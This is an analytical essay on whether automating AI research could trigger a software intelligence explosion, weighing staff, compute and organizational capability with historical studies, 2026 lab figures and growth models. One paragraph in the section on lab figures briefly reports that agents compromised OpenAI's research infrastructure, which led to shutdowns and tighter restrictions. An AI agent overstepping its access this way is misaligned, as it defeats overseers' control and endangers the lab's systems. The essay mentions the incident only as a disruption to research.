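The losses were largest among coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, at about 17%, compared with about 6% for the rest. Access to funding seems to have mattered less. Coauthors of the best-funded stars did not lose significantly more than others, and neither did coauthors of stars who had sat on government grant panels.

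Sharing an employer with the star made no clear difference either. Coauthors at the same institution lost about 5% and those elsewhere about 9%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues warn that this comparison mixes several effects, because an institution may compensate for the death, while local colleagues lose an ally in competing for resources such as laboratory space.

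In academic medicine, the knowledge that makes scientists more productive seems to belong mainly to research communities that span institutions. Only 12% of the coauthors worked at the star's institution, and many ran their own laboratories. At a frontier AI company, where much of the research is secret, researchers share ideas mostly with colleagues at the same company, so the loss of a star would look like damage to the institution.

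The damage to science as a whole may also be smaller than the coauthors' losses suggest, because a dominant scientist can hold back some research while helping other research. In later work, Azoulay and Graff Zivin found that after a star dies, scientists who had not been active in the field enter it, and their contributions are disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

### People who change employers

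When people move, economists can observe the same person in different institutions. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda followed star security analysts, who evaluate companies for investors. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda (2004) used data on investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars who changed employers performed worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years.

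The decline was worst for analysts who moved to firms with weaker capabilities or moved without their teammates. Performance also fell for analysts who moved between equivalent firms, but only for two years. Those who moved to firms with better capabilities, or brought teammates along, had no significant decline.

These differences help show what the institution contributed. A two-year decline at an equivalent firm suggests that analysts lost knowledge of particular people and systems, which they could rebuild. A longer decline at a weaker firm suggests that the old firm's better resources had been helping them. Since bringing teammates prevented a significant decline, part of what looked like the firm's contribution came from a small group that could leave together.

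But analysts don't move at random. A star whose performance is already declining may be more willing to accept an offer from a weaker firm. This could explain some of the pattern, but it doesn't explain as easily why the decline would end after two years at an equivalent firm.

Surgeons allow a closer comparison, because a surgeon who works at several hospitals in the same year has the same age, training and total experience at each. Hiller (2024) explains in *The Surgeon Shuffle* that cardiac surgeons tend to work this way, and that the economist Pauline Mourot uses this to separate the surgeon's contribution from the hospital's.

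As a heart surgeon does more operations at a hospital, the death rate among the surgeon's patients there falls significantly. Doing more operations at other hospitals doesn't significantly lower it. The surgeon has practiced the same procedure in both cases, so some of the skill must be specific to the hospital, perhaps because it depends on knowing the local team and equipment.

This kind of skill is specific to a particular pairing of person and institution. Mourot therefore estimates interactions between surgeons and hospitals as well as their separate contributions. Because deaths are rare, estimates for individual surgeons and hospitals are noisy, so Mourot first sorts both into groups with similar survival rates. If the interactions are large, the same hospital helps some surgeons more than others, so no single number describes its contribution. A laboratory's code base might similarly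 save a lot of time for engineers who know it and very little for a newcomer.

### Differences between drug companies

Drug research resembles work in an AI laboratory more closely than the other settings do. Teams share equipment, managers divide a budget among competing projects, and companies keep much of what they learn to themselves. Henderson and Cockburn (1994), in *Measuring Competence?*, obtained internal data on individual research programs at ten major pharmaceutical companies. They distinguished "component" competence, or skill in a particular area of research, from "architectural" competence, the ability to combine those skills across the company. Together, the two appeared to explain a significant fraction of the differences in research productivity between companies.

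That figure is a share of variation, not an elasticity, and it may include things other than organization. Studies that compare firms often find persistent differences between them, which strategy researchers tend to interpret as differences in capabilities. Economists more often suspect measurement errors, for example in a firm's capital stock or the prices it pays. These studies also tend to ignore differences between individuals, so a company with unusually good chemists can appear to have an unusually good organization.

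Another explanation is the mix of research projects, which changes slowly. Henderson and Cockburn's *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* found that this mix accounts for a significant part of the differences between companies that earlier studies had reported. The mix reflects organizational capability if managers chose it well, and luck if the company simply started out in a field where discoveries were easier.

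The same work found advantages in sharing fixed costs and in using knowledge from one program in another, which a count of researchers would not capture. It also found that spillovers between companies may play a major role in raising productivity. *The Origins of Industrial Scientific Discoveries* (Adams and Clemmons, 2008) reached a similar conclusion using scientific papers from 200 leading US R&D firms between 1981 and 1999. These firms built on past research from both inside and outside the company, but most of the returns to scale came from outside knowledge, so some of a company's research output depends on work done elsewhere rather than on its own researchers or organization.

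### From these studies to a value of r

Most of this evidence concerns the level of research output. Suppose a laboratory loses an important team and its research input falls permanently to 8% below plan. If r is 1, software efficiency ends up 8% lower than it would otherwise have been, but growth returns to its old rate. An institution changes the long-run growth rate only if its contribution keeps growing or shrinking.

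| Evidence | Level or growth | Main difference from AI software research |
|---|---|---|
| Waldinger, dismissals and bombing | Level, with a lasting effect only for people | University scientists depended less on shared code and large clusters |
| Azoulay and colleagues, deaths of stars | Level, with losses that build up over several years | Scientists publish their results and often run independent laboratories |
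| Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, analysts who move | Level, for two years or for five and more | Analysts interpret companies for clients and don't build on a shared technical system |
| Surgeons at several hospitals | Level, at each hospital | Surgeons repeat a known procedure and soon learn whether it worked |
| Henderson and Cockburn, drug companies | Level differences between companies | Testing a drug takes much longer than testing a change to software |
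| Knott, research quotient | Change over several decades | The output is revenue, not technical progress |

Waldinger's estimates come closest to providing a weight for O in the formula. They give university buildings a quarter of the elasticity of researchers. If O had the same relative weight and grew as fast as staff, OpenAI's headcount-fitted return of 1.29 would imply a labor-only return of 1.03, leaving compute aside. That is just above the threshold, but it would fall below if O had two-thirds of labor's weight.

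The weight of one quarter is probably too low. A bombed building is easier to replace than a code base that thousands of experiments depend on, and the dismissed scientists took part of their departments' organizational capability with them. The evidence on surgeons and analysts suggests that some institutional advantages are hard to buy quickly, although a team that moves together can keep part of them. A higher weight would lower the labor-only return only if O at AI companies has been growing, and these historical cases can't show whether it has.

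## What do AI companies' own figures show beyond headcount?

The companies' figures show that AI labor, which headcount leaves out, grew far faster than staff in 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI rose from about $14 a day in late March to $2,400 a day by autumn. The figures don't show how much research progress resulted, and they provide only indirect evidence about organizational capability.

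### Who counts as a researcher

The earlier calculations used the growth rate of OpenAI's total staff, 2.3-fold a year, which includes employees such as salespeople and lawyers. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, half of them in research, and a year later has 2,300, a third of them in research. Its research staff has grown from 500 to about 767, or 1.5-fold. If software efficiency tripled over the year, the return is about 2.6 per doubling of research staff, twice the 1.29 from total staff. If research's share of the workforce had risen instead, using total staff would overstate the return.

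Even a count of research staff covers several kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses "researcher" for any member of the research organization, including some who build infrastructure, manage projects or support others. Those in these supporting roles create much of a laboratory's organizational capability, but in a headcount they count as ordinary research labor. If 50 engineers switch from running experiments to improving the experiment scheduler, organizational capability grows but the headcount stays the same.

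A staff count can also miss outside experts whom a laboratory pays to write training examples. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists R&D spending on data separately from spending on people, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, but a laboratory that pays these experts for data is buying human labor.

### More experiments per person

Most research compute goes to finding improvements rather than to training the models that companies release. Epoch AI estimates the share at 90% for OpenAI in 2024, and Denain and Wu (March 2026) found a similar pattern in the public filings of Chinese companies.

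At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. If the number of experimenters doubles and each runs 50% more experiments, the laboratory runs three times as many experiments, but an analyst who counts only people attributes all of the extra progress to the doubling of headcount.

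The cause of the rise is unclear. OpenAI found that it accompanied greater use of Codex, its coding agent, but notes that its available compute also grew significantly. Agents could have raised the number by writing code for experiments and fixing runs that crashed, which would count as AI labor, but more chips alone could also have raised it.

The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure of experimental compute, because a hundred small runs count for more than one run near the scale of a frontier model. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of whether researchers can replace compute changed completely depending on which of these they used as the input. The average also covers only people who ran experiments, so it could fall even as the total rose if agents made it easy for many more people to run one or two.

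### AI labor at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI has published more about AI labor than about any other input. Its September report has most of the figures on how much AI its researchers use, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) updates several of them. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) gives the figure for March.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
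| Median AI use per researcher per day, at list prices | $14 (late March) | Over $600 (mid-August), then $2,400 (November report) |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | Below 1 (before June) | 3.1 (mid-August) |
| Tasks of 2–4 hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours that agents completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

The rise from $14 to $600 in four and a half months is about 43-fold, or a doubling about every 26 days. This fits Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Over a year of 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000.

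OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. AI labor therefore probably had little effect on the published estimates of r, since nearly all of their data come from before 2026. But AI labor would matter a great deal if an analyst extended the same staff series through 2026 and counted nothing else.

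The spending figures are hard to convert into an amount of labor, partly because the median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users spend. In August the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. If the top tenth used at least that much and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average was at least $940. If use followed a log-normal distribution, which is common for quantities that vary this widely, the average was about $3,800, six times the median. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November top users' bills had reached $23,000 a day.

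AI labor's share of the research budget depends on the average value of AI used per researcher. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year and experiments cost another $2 million per researcher, in line with OpenAI's compute share of 0.67. If average AI use equals the median of $600,000 a year, AI labor accounts for 17% of spending. If the average is six times the median, as in the log-normal case, the share is 55%. In Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' more favorable calibration, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is an AI labor share of about half of R&D spending, so the median alone can't show which side of the threshold OpenAI is on.

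Using list prices adds to the uncertainty. If OpenAI's own cost were half the list price, the 55% would fall to 38%. But chips that run research agents can't serve paying customers at the same time, so when chips are scarce, the list price may be closer to the agents' true cost to the company.

Prices also vary between models of similar ability. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a report by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a score of 53 on the company's index at $3.26 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 at what works out to about $0.74 per task. A researcher who switched from Astra to Sol for the same tasks would cut recorded spending by more than three-quarters and lose one point of measured ability on that index.

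Counting the text that models produce avoids the problem of prices, but it doesn't measure how valuable that text is. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, measured output in tokens, the small chunks of text that models generate. It found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role, but OpenAI's lawyers probably didn't do 13 times as much legal work. Agents produce a lot of text while they read files, try commands and correct themselves, so switching from chatbots to agents raises the token count even when the finished work is similar.

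### What an agent's workday is worth

Agent-workdays look closer to a headcount. OpenAI adds up the time its agents spend running and divides by eight hours. By mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human workday, the organization's effective workforce would have been 4.1 times its headcount.

An agent's day is probably worth much less than a person's, but even a low value makes a difference. If it is worth a tenth as much, agents added at most 10% to human labor at the start of June, when they ran for less time in total than people worked, and 31% by mid-August. Labor per employee would then have grown by at least 19% in two and a half months. At a hiring rate of 2.3-fold a year, headcount would also have grown by about 19% over that period, so a staff count would have missed half of the growth in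 research labor.

The success rates give some idea of where agents save more time. In its November report, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Suppose a task of each kind takes someone three hours, checking the agent's work takes 45 minutes, and the person has to do the whole task if the agent failed. Delegating the monitoring task then saves about 1.6 hours on average. Delegating the coding task saves nothing on average, because a 25% chance of avoiding three hours of work gives an expected saving of 45 minutes, which is the time spent checking.

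Agents have also improved at longer tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents' success rate without help rose from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The September report, which also counted successes with help, found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of this length.

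A success rate covers only the tasks researchers chose to delegate. It understates agents' improvement if researchers delegate harder work as agents get better, and it overstates the share of research agents could do if researchers learn to delegate only the tasks agents handle well. In its September analysis, OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents produced, so the rates provide little evidence about decisions on which experiments a laboratory runs.

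Another way to value agents is to measure the work their users complete. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex and had AI models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours' worth of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimate as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. Codex is also a software product, so these figures don't measure progress in training models.

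OpenAI says in its September report that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its measures of code and agent use, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. It still concludes that agents are meaningfully accelerating research.

### Three companies, three measures

Other companies have published figures that look similar but aren't comparable. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of R&D work that AI finished without close human supervision, which was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. Google DeepMind found that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so about 12% didn't.

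Anthropic's percentage is a share of R&D work, Google's is a share of code changes, and OpenAI's is a success rate on delegated tasks of a certain length. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI, at 46%, has automated the most research and Google the least. If a laboratory delegated 5% of its work to AI and the AI succeeded at half of it, the laboratory would score 50% on OpenAI's measure and 2.5% on a measure like Anthropic's.

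The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, but as late as March 2026 AI completed only 1% of the company's R&D work with high-level supervision. Most of that code must have come from AI systems that people were closely directing. Tadepalli complains that each developer reports different statistics on research acceleration and that nobody knows whether these are the right ones for forecasting an explosion.

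### Organization as an explanation

Google DeepMind has come closest to naming its organization as an input. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, its previous model above the smaller Flash line. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and instead credited Argon's above-trend performance to more compute and more organizational investment.

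"Organizational investment" could mean several things. Google might have moved researchers from other projects to Gemini, which would be an increase in labor even if the company's total staff stayed the same. It might have improved the tools and procedures that Gemini's researchers use, which would be organizational capability in the sense used here. Or it might have given Gemini higher priority when teams competed for chips, which would be closer to an increase in compute. A count of Google DeepMind's staff would not show any of these changes.

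Whichever it was, the explanation concerns one model. A single reorganization would bias an estimate of r only if the years in the data included it, or if the company kept making similar improvements. Google increased compute at the same time, so Argon's score also can't show how much the organizational part contributed.

A few weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, emphasized something different. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) traces the remark to a *Financial Times* interview and adds that AI systems now help the company's researchers design models, generate training data and debug.

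This account and the October report could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If r is 1, research input has to triple every year to keep software efficiency tripling, because ideas get harder to find. AI could supply much of that increase, and so be a major factor in the gains, without changing the pace of progress. Kavukcuoglu also didn't claim that the loop runs without people, which fits the October report's second finding, that AI is automating some parts of research but humans remain involved.

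The faster release schedule is weaker evidence. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth. They also followed a gap of more than seven months without a new proprietary model above the Flash line, so releasing several close together doesn't necessarily mean that Google made faster progress.

OpenAI's data contain another hint about organization, a fall in requests for help. Researchers posted less often in one of the company's main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them to work on improving its systems.

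If agents can now explain the company's infrastructure to newcomers, they have replaced some of the shared knowledge that newcomers used to get from colleagues. An analyst could count this as either AI labor or better organizational capability, so the two categories start to overlap. The team that gave up its office hours is a clearer case, because its staff now spend more time building tools, a change that headcount wouldn't show.

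The other hint comes from a disruption at OpenAI. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new environment, and OpenAI also paused this kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company still had its researchers and chips, but for a time it could do less of this research.

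A second set of restrictions, on August 7, applied only to Astra models. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59%, and the allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the loss. Those percentages imply that Astra-class work had accounted for about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had switched to different experiments, a change that would not be visible in staff numbers or total compute. The data don't show how much the switch slowed progress, so they can't be used to estimate an elasticity for organizational capability.

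### Do companies with more staff build better models?

An estimate of how much staff matters would depend heavily on the date if it compared companies' headcounts and benchmark scores, which are often public. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index, 12 points behind GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Argon then matched Astra's 53. An analyst who compared the companies just before and just after Argon's release would have reached different conclusions about Google, although its staff had hardly changed.

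The expected effect of staff is also small compared with this noise. Suppose two companies have the same compute and both improve software efficiency threefold a year, but one has always had twice as many researchers. With the labor-only return of 0.32 calculated for OpenAI, the company with more researchers would have software about 25% more efficient, a lead of less than two and a half months. With the headcount-fitted return of 1.29, which assumes that compute grows with staff, the lead would be almost ten months. Google went more than seven months between large models, so release dates alone could create or hide the smaller lead.

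Even a strong correlation between staff and scores wouldn't show that more staff raise scores, because a successful model also brings in the money to hire more people. The staff figures may not be comparable, since Google DeepMind can draw on the engineers and infrastructure of the rest of Google, while OpenAI's headcount includes its sales force. There are also too few frontier companies for any statistical method to separate the effects of staff, compute and organization.

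Benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of software efficiency. Argon and Astra both scored 53, but Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra used 27,000. Two companies can therefore appear equal on the index even when one company's model uses more than twice as many tokens to do the same work.

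## Would the fitted parameter hold for a laboratory staffed by AI?

The fitted parameter would hold only if the laboratory's organizational capability (O) kept growing with its AI workforce. If O stayed fixed, progress could slow after automation even at a laboratory whose return, fitted to headcount, is 1.29, above the threshold of 1.

Forethought describes full automation as having AI systems that can substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. A remote worker depends on the employer's code, experiment logs and managers. The usual calculation replaces people with AI copies in proportion to software efficiency (A), but it has no term for the code, logs or managers.

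### Four things that could happen to the organization

The calculation below adds O to that model. It is an illustration, not a published result. It sets compute aside and uses the same made-up weights as before, 0.6 for researchers (a) and 0.4 for O (b):

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) (L^a O^b)^λ, with L = kA

Suppose that O kept pace with staff in the past, and that λ = 1 and β = 0.773, values that reproduce OpenAI's 1.29. An analyst who ignores O would attribute all of λ to labor. On that assumption, each doubling of A would multiply the pace of progress by 2^(λ−β), or 1.17, so progress would speed up.

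Now suppose O stays as the human staff left it. The pace is then proportional to A^(aλ−β), so progress accelerates only if aλ is larger than β. Here aλ is 0.6 and β is 0.773, so each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 0.89 and progress slows.

The result changes if AI staff build O themselves. Suppose they add to it in proportion to their number, and nothing they build becomes obsolete:

dO/dt = κL = κkA

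Dividing this by dA/dt removes time from the problem:

dO/dA = (κ k^(1−aλ)/θ) A^(β−aλ) O^(−bλ)

Integrating shows that O eventually grows in proportion to A^((1+β−aλ)/(1+bλ)), provided that aλ is below 1 + β. Putting that back into the Jones law makes the pace proportional to

A^(((a+b)λ−β)/(1+bλ))

Progress now accelerates if (a + b)λ is larger than β, the condition the headcount fit implies. But it accelerates more slowly. The exponent is 0.162 instead of 0.227, so each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 1.12 instead of 1.17. This is because O is a stock that builds up over time, so it falls behind when everything else speeds up. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce but raises O by only 79%.

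*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a rule for when progress accelerates. The elasticities along each feedback loop are multiplied together, and the sum across loops must be above 1. In this example, the effect of existing software on new improvements contributes 1 − β, or 0.227. The loop through AI labor contributes 0.6, which brings the total to 0.827, too low for acceleration. The tools and knowledge that AI staff build contribute another 0.4 × 0.838, or about 0.335, through O, which raises the total to 1.162, enough for progress to accelerate.

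O might also grow independently of the laboratory's workforce, for example because it comes from public science. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then the same as with a frozen O, but progress settles at a growth rate of bλg_O/(β − aλ) instead of fading away. If O kept growing at 0.85 log points a year, software efficiency would grow steadily by about 2 log points, or sevenfold, every year, much faster than the threefold growth in the OpenAI data.

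Finally, AI staff might be unable to use part of what people built, or they might organize themselves better than people did. If they could use only half of O, the pace would drop by 24% at the switch (0.5^0.4 = 0.76). If their better organization amounted to doubling O, the pace would rise by 32%. Neither shift changes the exponent on A, so neither moves the threshold. Either shift could accompany any of the other outcomes.

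The table compares outcomes for a laboratory whose first doubling of software efficiency after automation takes one month. The row in which AI staff build O assumes that O has already caught up with the AI workforce.

| What happens to O | Condition for acceleration | Pace after each doubling of A | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst ignores it | λ > β | × 1.17 | 5.4 months |
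| AI staff build it | (a + b)λ > β | × 1.12 | 6.4 months |
| It grows at a fixed outside rate (0.85) | aλ > β | Slows toward sevenfold growth a year | 15 months |
| It stays frozen | aλ > β | × 0.89 | 18 months |

The time needed for ten doublings of A, a thousandfold improvement, differs by only a month between ignoring O and having AI staff build it, although the gap grows later. A tenfold rise in pace takes about 15 doublings of A if O plays no part and about 20 if AI staff have to build it. Freezing O matters much more, because the same thousandfold improvement then takes three times as long.

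Ignoring O doesn't always exaggerate the acceleration. If O grew only half as fast as staff in the past, the headcount-fitted return would still be 1.29, but β would have to be 0.618 to match it. With O frozen, the factor would then be 0.99, so the pace would hardly change. If AI staff built O in proportion to their own number, the factor would be 1.21, higher than the 1.17 that the analyst expected, because the human laboratory would have built O more slowly than it added staff.

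### The moment of the switch

These factors describe how the pace changes with each doubling. Switching to AI staff would also change the pace at once, because the workforce would be much larger. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from the amount of text that models can produce. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that run for up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million.

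This calculation assumes today's running costs and counts each eight-hour run as a researcher's day, whether or not anyone can combine the results. But even the low end of its range is hundreds of times the staff of a frontier company.

If research labor rises a thousandfold, the pace of progress also rises a thousandfold with λ at 1 and O ignored. With O frozen, it rises 63-fold (1,000^0.6), which is still a large speed-up. The pace would then slow gradually, taking about 35 doublings of A to return to its level before automation, and software might reach its limits before then.

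If AI staff build O, its growth will at first lag behind the growth in labor. In a human laboratory where O had kept pace with headcount and nothing became obsolete, the existing staff would add 85% to O in a year if hiring stopped. A workforce a thousand times as large, and equally good at building O, would double it in about ten hours. O would be about 70 times as large after a month, and would take 14 months to match the thousandfold rise in labor.

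It sounds absurd that a company could take just ten hours to double everything it has learned about doing research. This suggests that at least some of O can't grow in proportion to labor, though the objection is stronger for some components of O than for others.

### Which parts could AI staff build?

Suppose AI staff can build only part of O, with a weight of b₁, and the rest stays frozen. Progress then accelerates if (a + b₁)λ is larger than β. With the numbers above, b₁ must exceed 0.173, or about 43% of O's total weight. AI staff would not need to reproduce the whole institution, but no one has measured each part's weight.

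Code and internal tools are the best candidates. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, and a fully automated laboratory could assign thousands of copies to work on its experiment scheduler while others ran experiments. But more code does not necessarily mean more capability, and the code base could get worse if copies add features faster than anyone simplifies them. With the stock of hardware fixed, AI staff can improve only the software that runs on the clusters, not their chips or wiring.

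Written records would probably be more useful to AI staff than to people. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new AI instances can start with identical weights and contexts, and can share code, experiment logs and other outputs without years of education or onboarding. A human newcomer reads a small fraction of what earlier colleagues wrote, whereas a laboratory could give every AI copy the notes relevant to its task. This would immediately increase the usable part of O, and the records would later grow as the AI staff documented their own work.

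But researchers may know things that the records leave out, such as which warnings during a training run are harmless, or that a promising idea failed because of a bug and deserves another try. The studies of surgeons and financial analysts suggest that some of this knowledge belongs to particular people working with particular teams. A laboratory that replaced all its staff would lose that knowledge immediately, much as German departments did when the Nazis dismissed their scientists. It would lose less if it kept its researchers for a year to answer questions.

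AI staff might be better at keeping know-how. Trammell notes that they will presumably not be tempted to leave and start competing companies, and that some models of economic growth imply large benefits from this. But researchers who change jobs carry ideas between companies, so if every laboratory kept its AI staff to itself, each might learn less from the others.

Management is the hardest component to classify. Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* divides research into codifiable tasks, which AI can take over, and irreducibly human ones. In this model, AI makes research cheaper, which encourages larger laboratories, but it also reduces the human work in each project. As AI improves, team size can therefore rise and then fall, with at most one peak. Mathematics is among the most codifiable fields, and individuals working with AI already produce research-grade results there.

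Rules can probably be written for assigning machines to experiments, but perhaps not, at least for a while, for deciding which of fifty ideas deserves a large share of the company's compute. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* predicts that AI systems' research taste, their judgement about what to work on, will be the main constraint after full automation. It therefore treats large productivity gains from automated coding as only weak evidence about later returns. If AI has poor taste and people continue to choose the projects, doubling the number of AI researchers will not double the number of good decisions those people can make in a week.

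Science from outside the laboratory would probably grow at its own rate. That rate could rise if universities and competitors also automated their research, but the feedback loop would then include the whole field, and a model of one company's staff and software would no longer describe it. A laboratory far ahead of everyone else might also find less and less outside work useful.

### Do institutions need time to learn?

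The main argument that O would grow fast is that AI researchers can share what they learn. Human organizations learn slowly partly because each person has to learn separately. If one AI researcher discovers that a certain data filter ruins training, it can add this to a shared log, and every other copy can use it within minutes. Copies can also turn a lesson into a tool, such as an automatic check for the faulty filter, while the original experiment is still running.

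The case against the parameter holding is that an organization has to do real projects to find out whether its methods work. A laboratory may believe it can pick the small-scale improvements that will still help in a frontier model, but to test that belief it has to train one, which can take three months or more. If it trains one model at a time, it gets about four full-scale tests a year, whether it employs a thousand researchers or a million.

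Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, a constraint Trammell calls serial depth. With more chips, a laboratory can run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens the sequence of computations in each one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a related argument about society in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They warn that institutions usually learn by trial and error over human lifetimes, which would be too slow if a century of technological progress happened in ten years. They suggest that for human decision-makers, this would be like living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Their examples include governments and regulators, not research laboratories. An organization run entirely by AI would avoid the limits of human attention, but those limits would still apply to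 a laboratory whose human managers had to approve every large training run.

Chan and colleagues mention two ways around long training runs. A laboratory can keep improving the same model after its main training run, and more efficient training methods let it reach a given level of ability in less time. They consider it unclear how far either approach can go. A laboratory can also learn from many small projects at once, although what it learns may not hold at a larger scale.

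In the illustration, a limit on how fast O can grow per year has the same effect as making O depend on the outside world. O grows at the maximum rate however many AI researchers try to build it, and growth in software efficiency settles at about 2.3 times that rate in log points (0.4/0.173). The condition for lasting acceleration is then the same as for a frozen O, and an AI workforce could fail to meet it even if it were better than people at every aspect of organization.

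Sharing also has a drawback, because copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell argues that even if every copy of an AI model were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's copies are much less varied than a human team of the same size. Trammell expects fine-tuning and continual learning to eventually reverse this, because neural networks are easier to change than brains.

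Fast learning is most plausible for tools and records, where copies can quickly see whether a change works, and slow learning is most plausible for judgements about large projects. If the other numbers in the illustration are right, whether progress accelerates then depends on whether tools and records account for more than 43% of O's weight.

### Are AI researchers more of the same input?

So far, one AI researcher has counted as one unit of labor. In the Jones law, units of labor add up, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli rejects this assumption with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The law implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

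Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. People can do any of them, while AI can do a share α. Within a task that AI can do, people and AI are interchangeable. Between tasks they are not, because doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of σ (below 1) and a fixed number of people L, research capacity can never exceed

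L (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If AI labor is unlimited and people do only the tasks AI can't, then at Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, research capacity rises at most about sixfold when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. If no one is available for the remaining tasks, output is zero. For the same reason, no number of novices can equal one leading researcher, since adding more novices doesn't help with a task that none of them can do.

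Research capacity also can't exceed the total amount of human and AI labor. If a laboratory has 1,000 people and AI labor equivalent to another 1,000, it can't do more than 2,000 researchers' work, even if the AI can perform 99% of tasks. Better capabilities let AI take on new tasks, but the laboratory then spreads the same amount of AI labor over more tasks.

In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion therefore requires efficiency to improve quickly enough to keep increasing the supply of AI labor, and capability to improve quickly enough to keep reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. Very fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* presents a similar model of research in general, in which the effect of AI depends on its share of tasks, its productivity at those tasks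 and the strength of bottlenecks.

Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. For frontier models it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this with the distribution of task lengths in METR's test suite and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. A bit less than half of the growth in the horizon comes from better software, and the rest from more compute.

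The resulting return for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold, but the estimate is uncertain. Across 200,000 simulated draws, the median is 2.01 and the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two returns in 80% of draws is more robust. If O grew half as fast as staff, the earlier rough calculation suggests that only about 31% of draws would meet the efficiency condition, so no more than that could meet both conditions.

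The model has no separate place for organizational capability, although one could treat some of it as tasks. Choosing between projects, for example, would be a task that humans do until AI can. The time horizon is a poor guide to when that happens. A manager may need five minutes to cancel a project but ten years of experience to know that it should be canceled. Tadepalli's method would classify this as a five-minute task, and therefore as one that AI mastered long ago.

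It also doesn't model a laboratory staffed only by AI, because humans keep some share of the tasks however good the technology becomes. Tadepalli says that analyzing full automation would require a different model. This one also leaves out experimental compute. Within each task, many mediocre attempts can still replace one excellent attempt, so the problem with the novices returns on a smaller scale.

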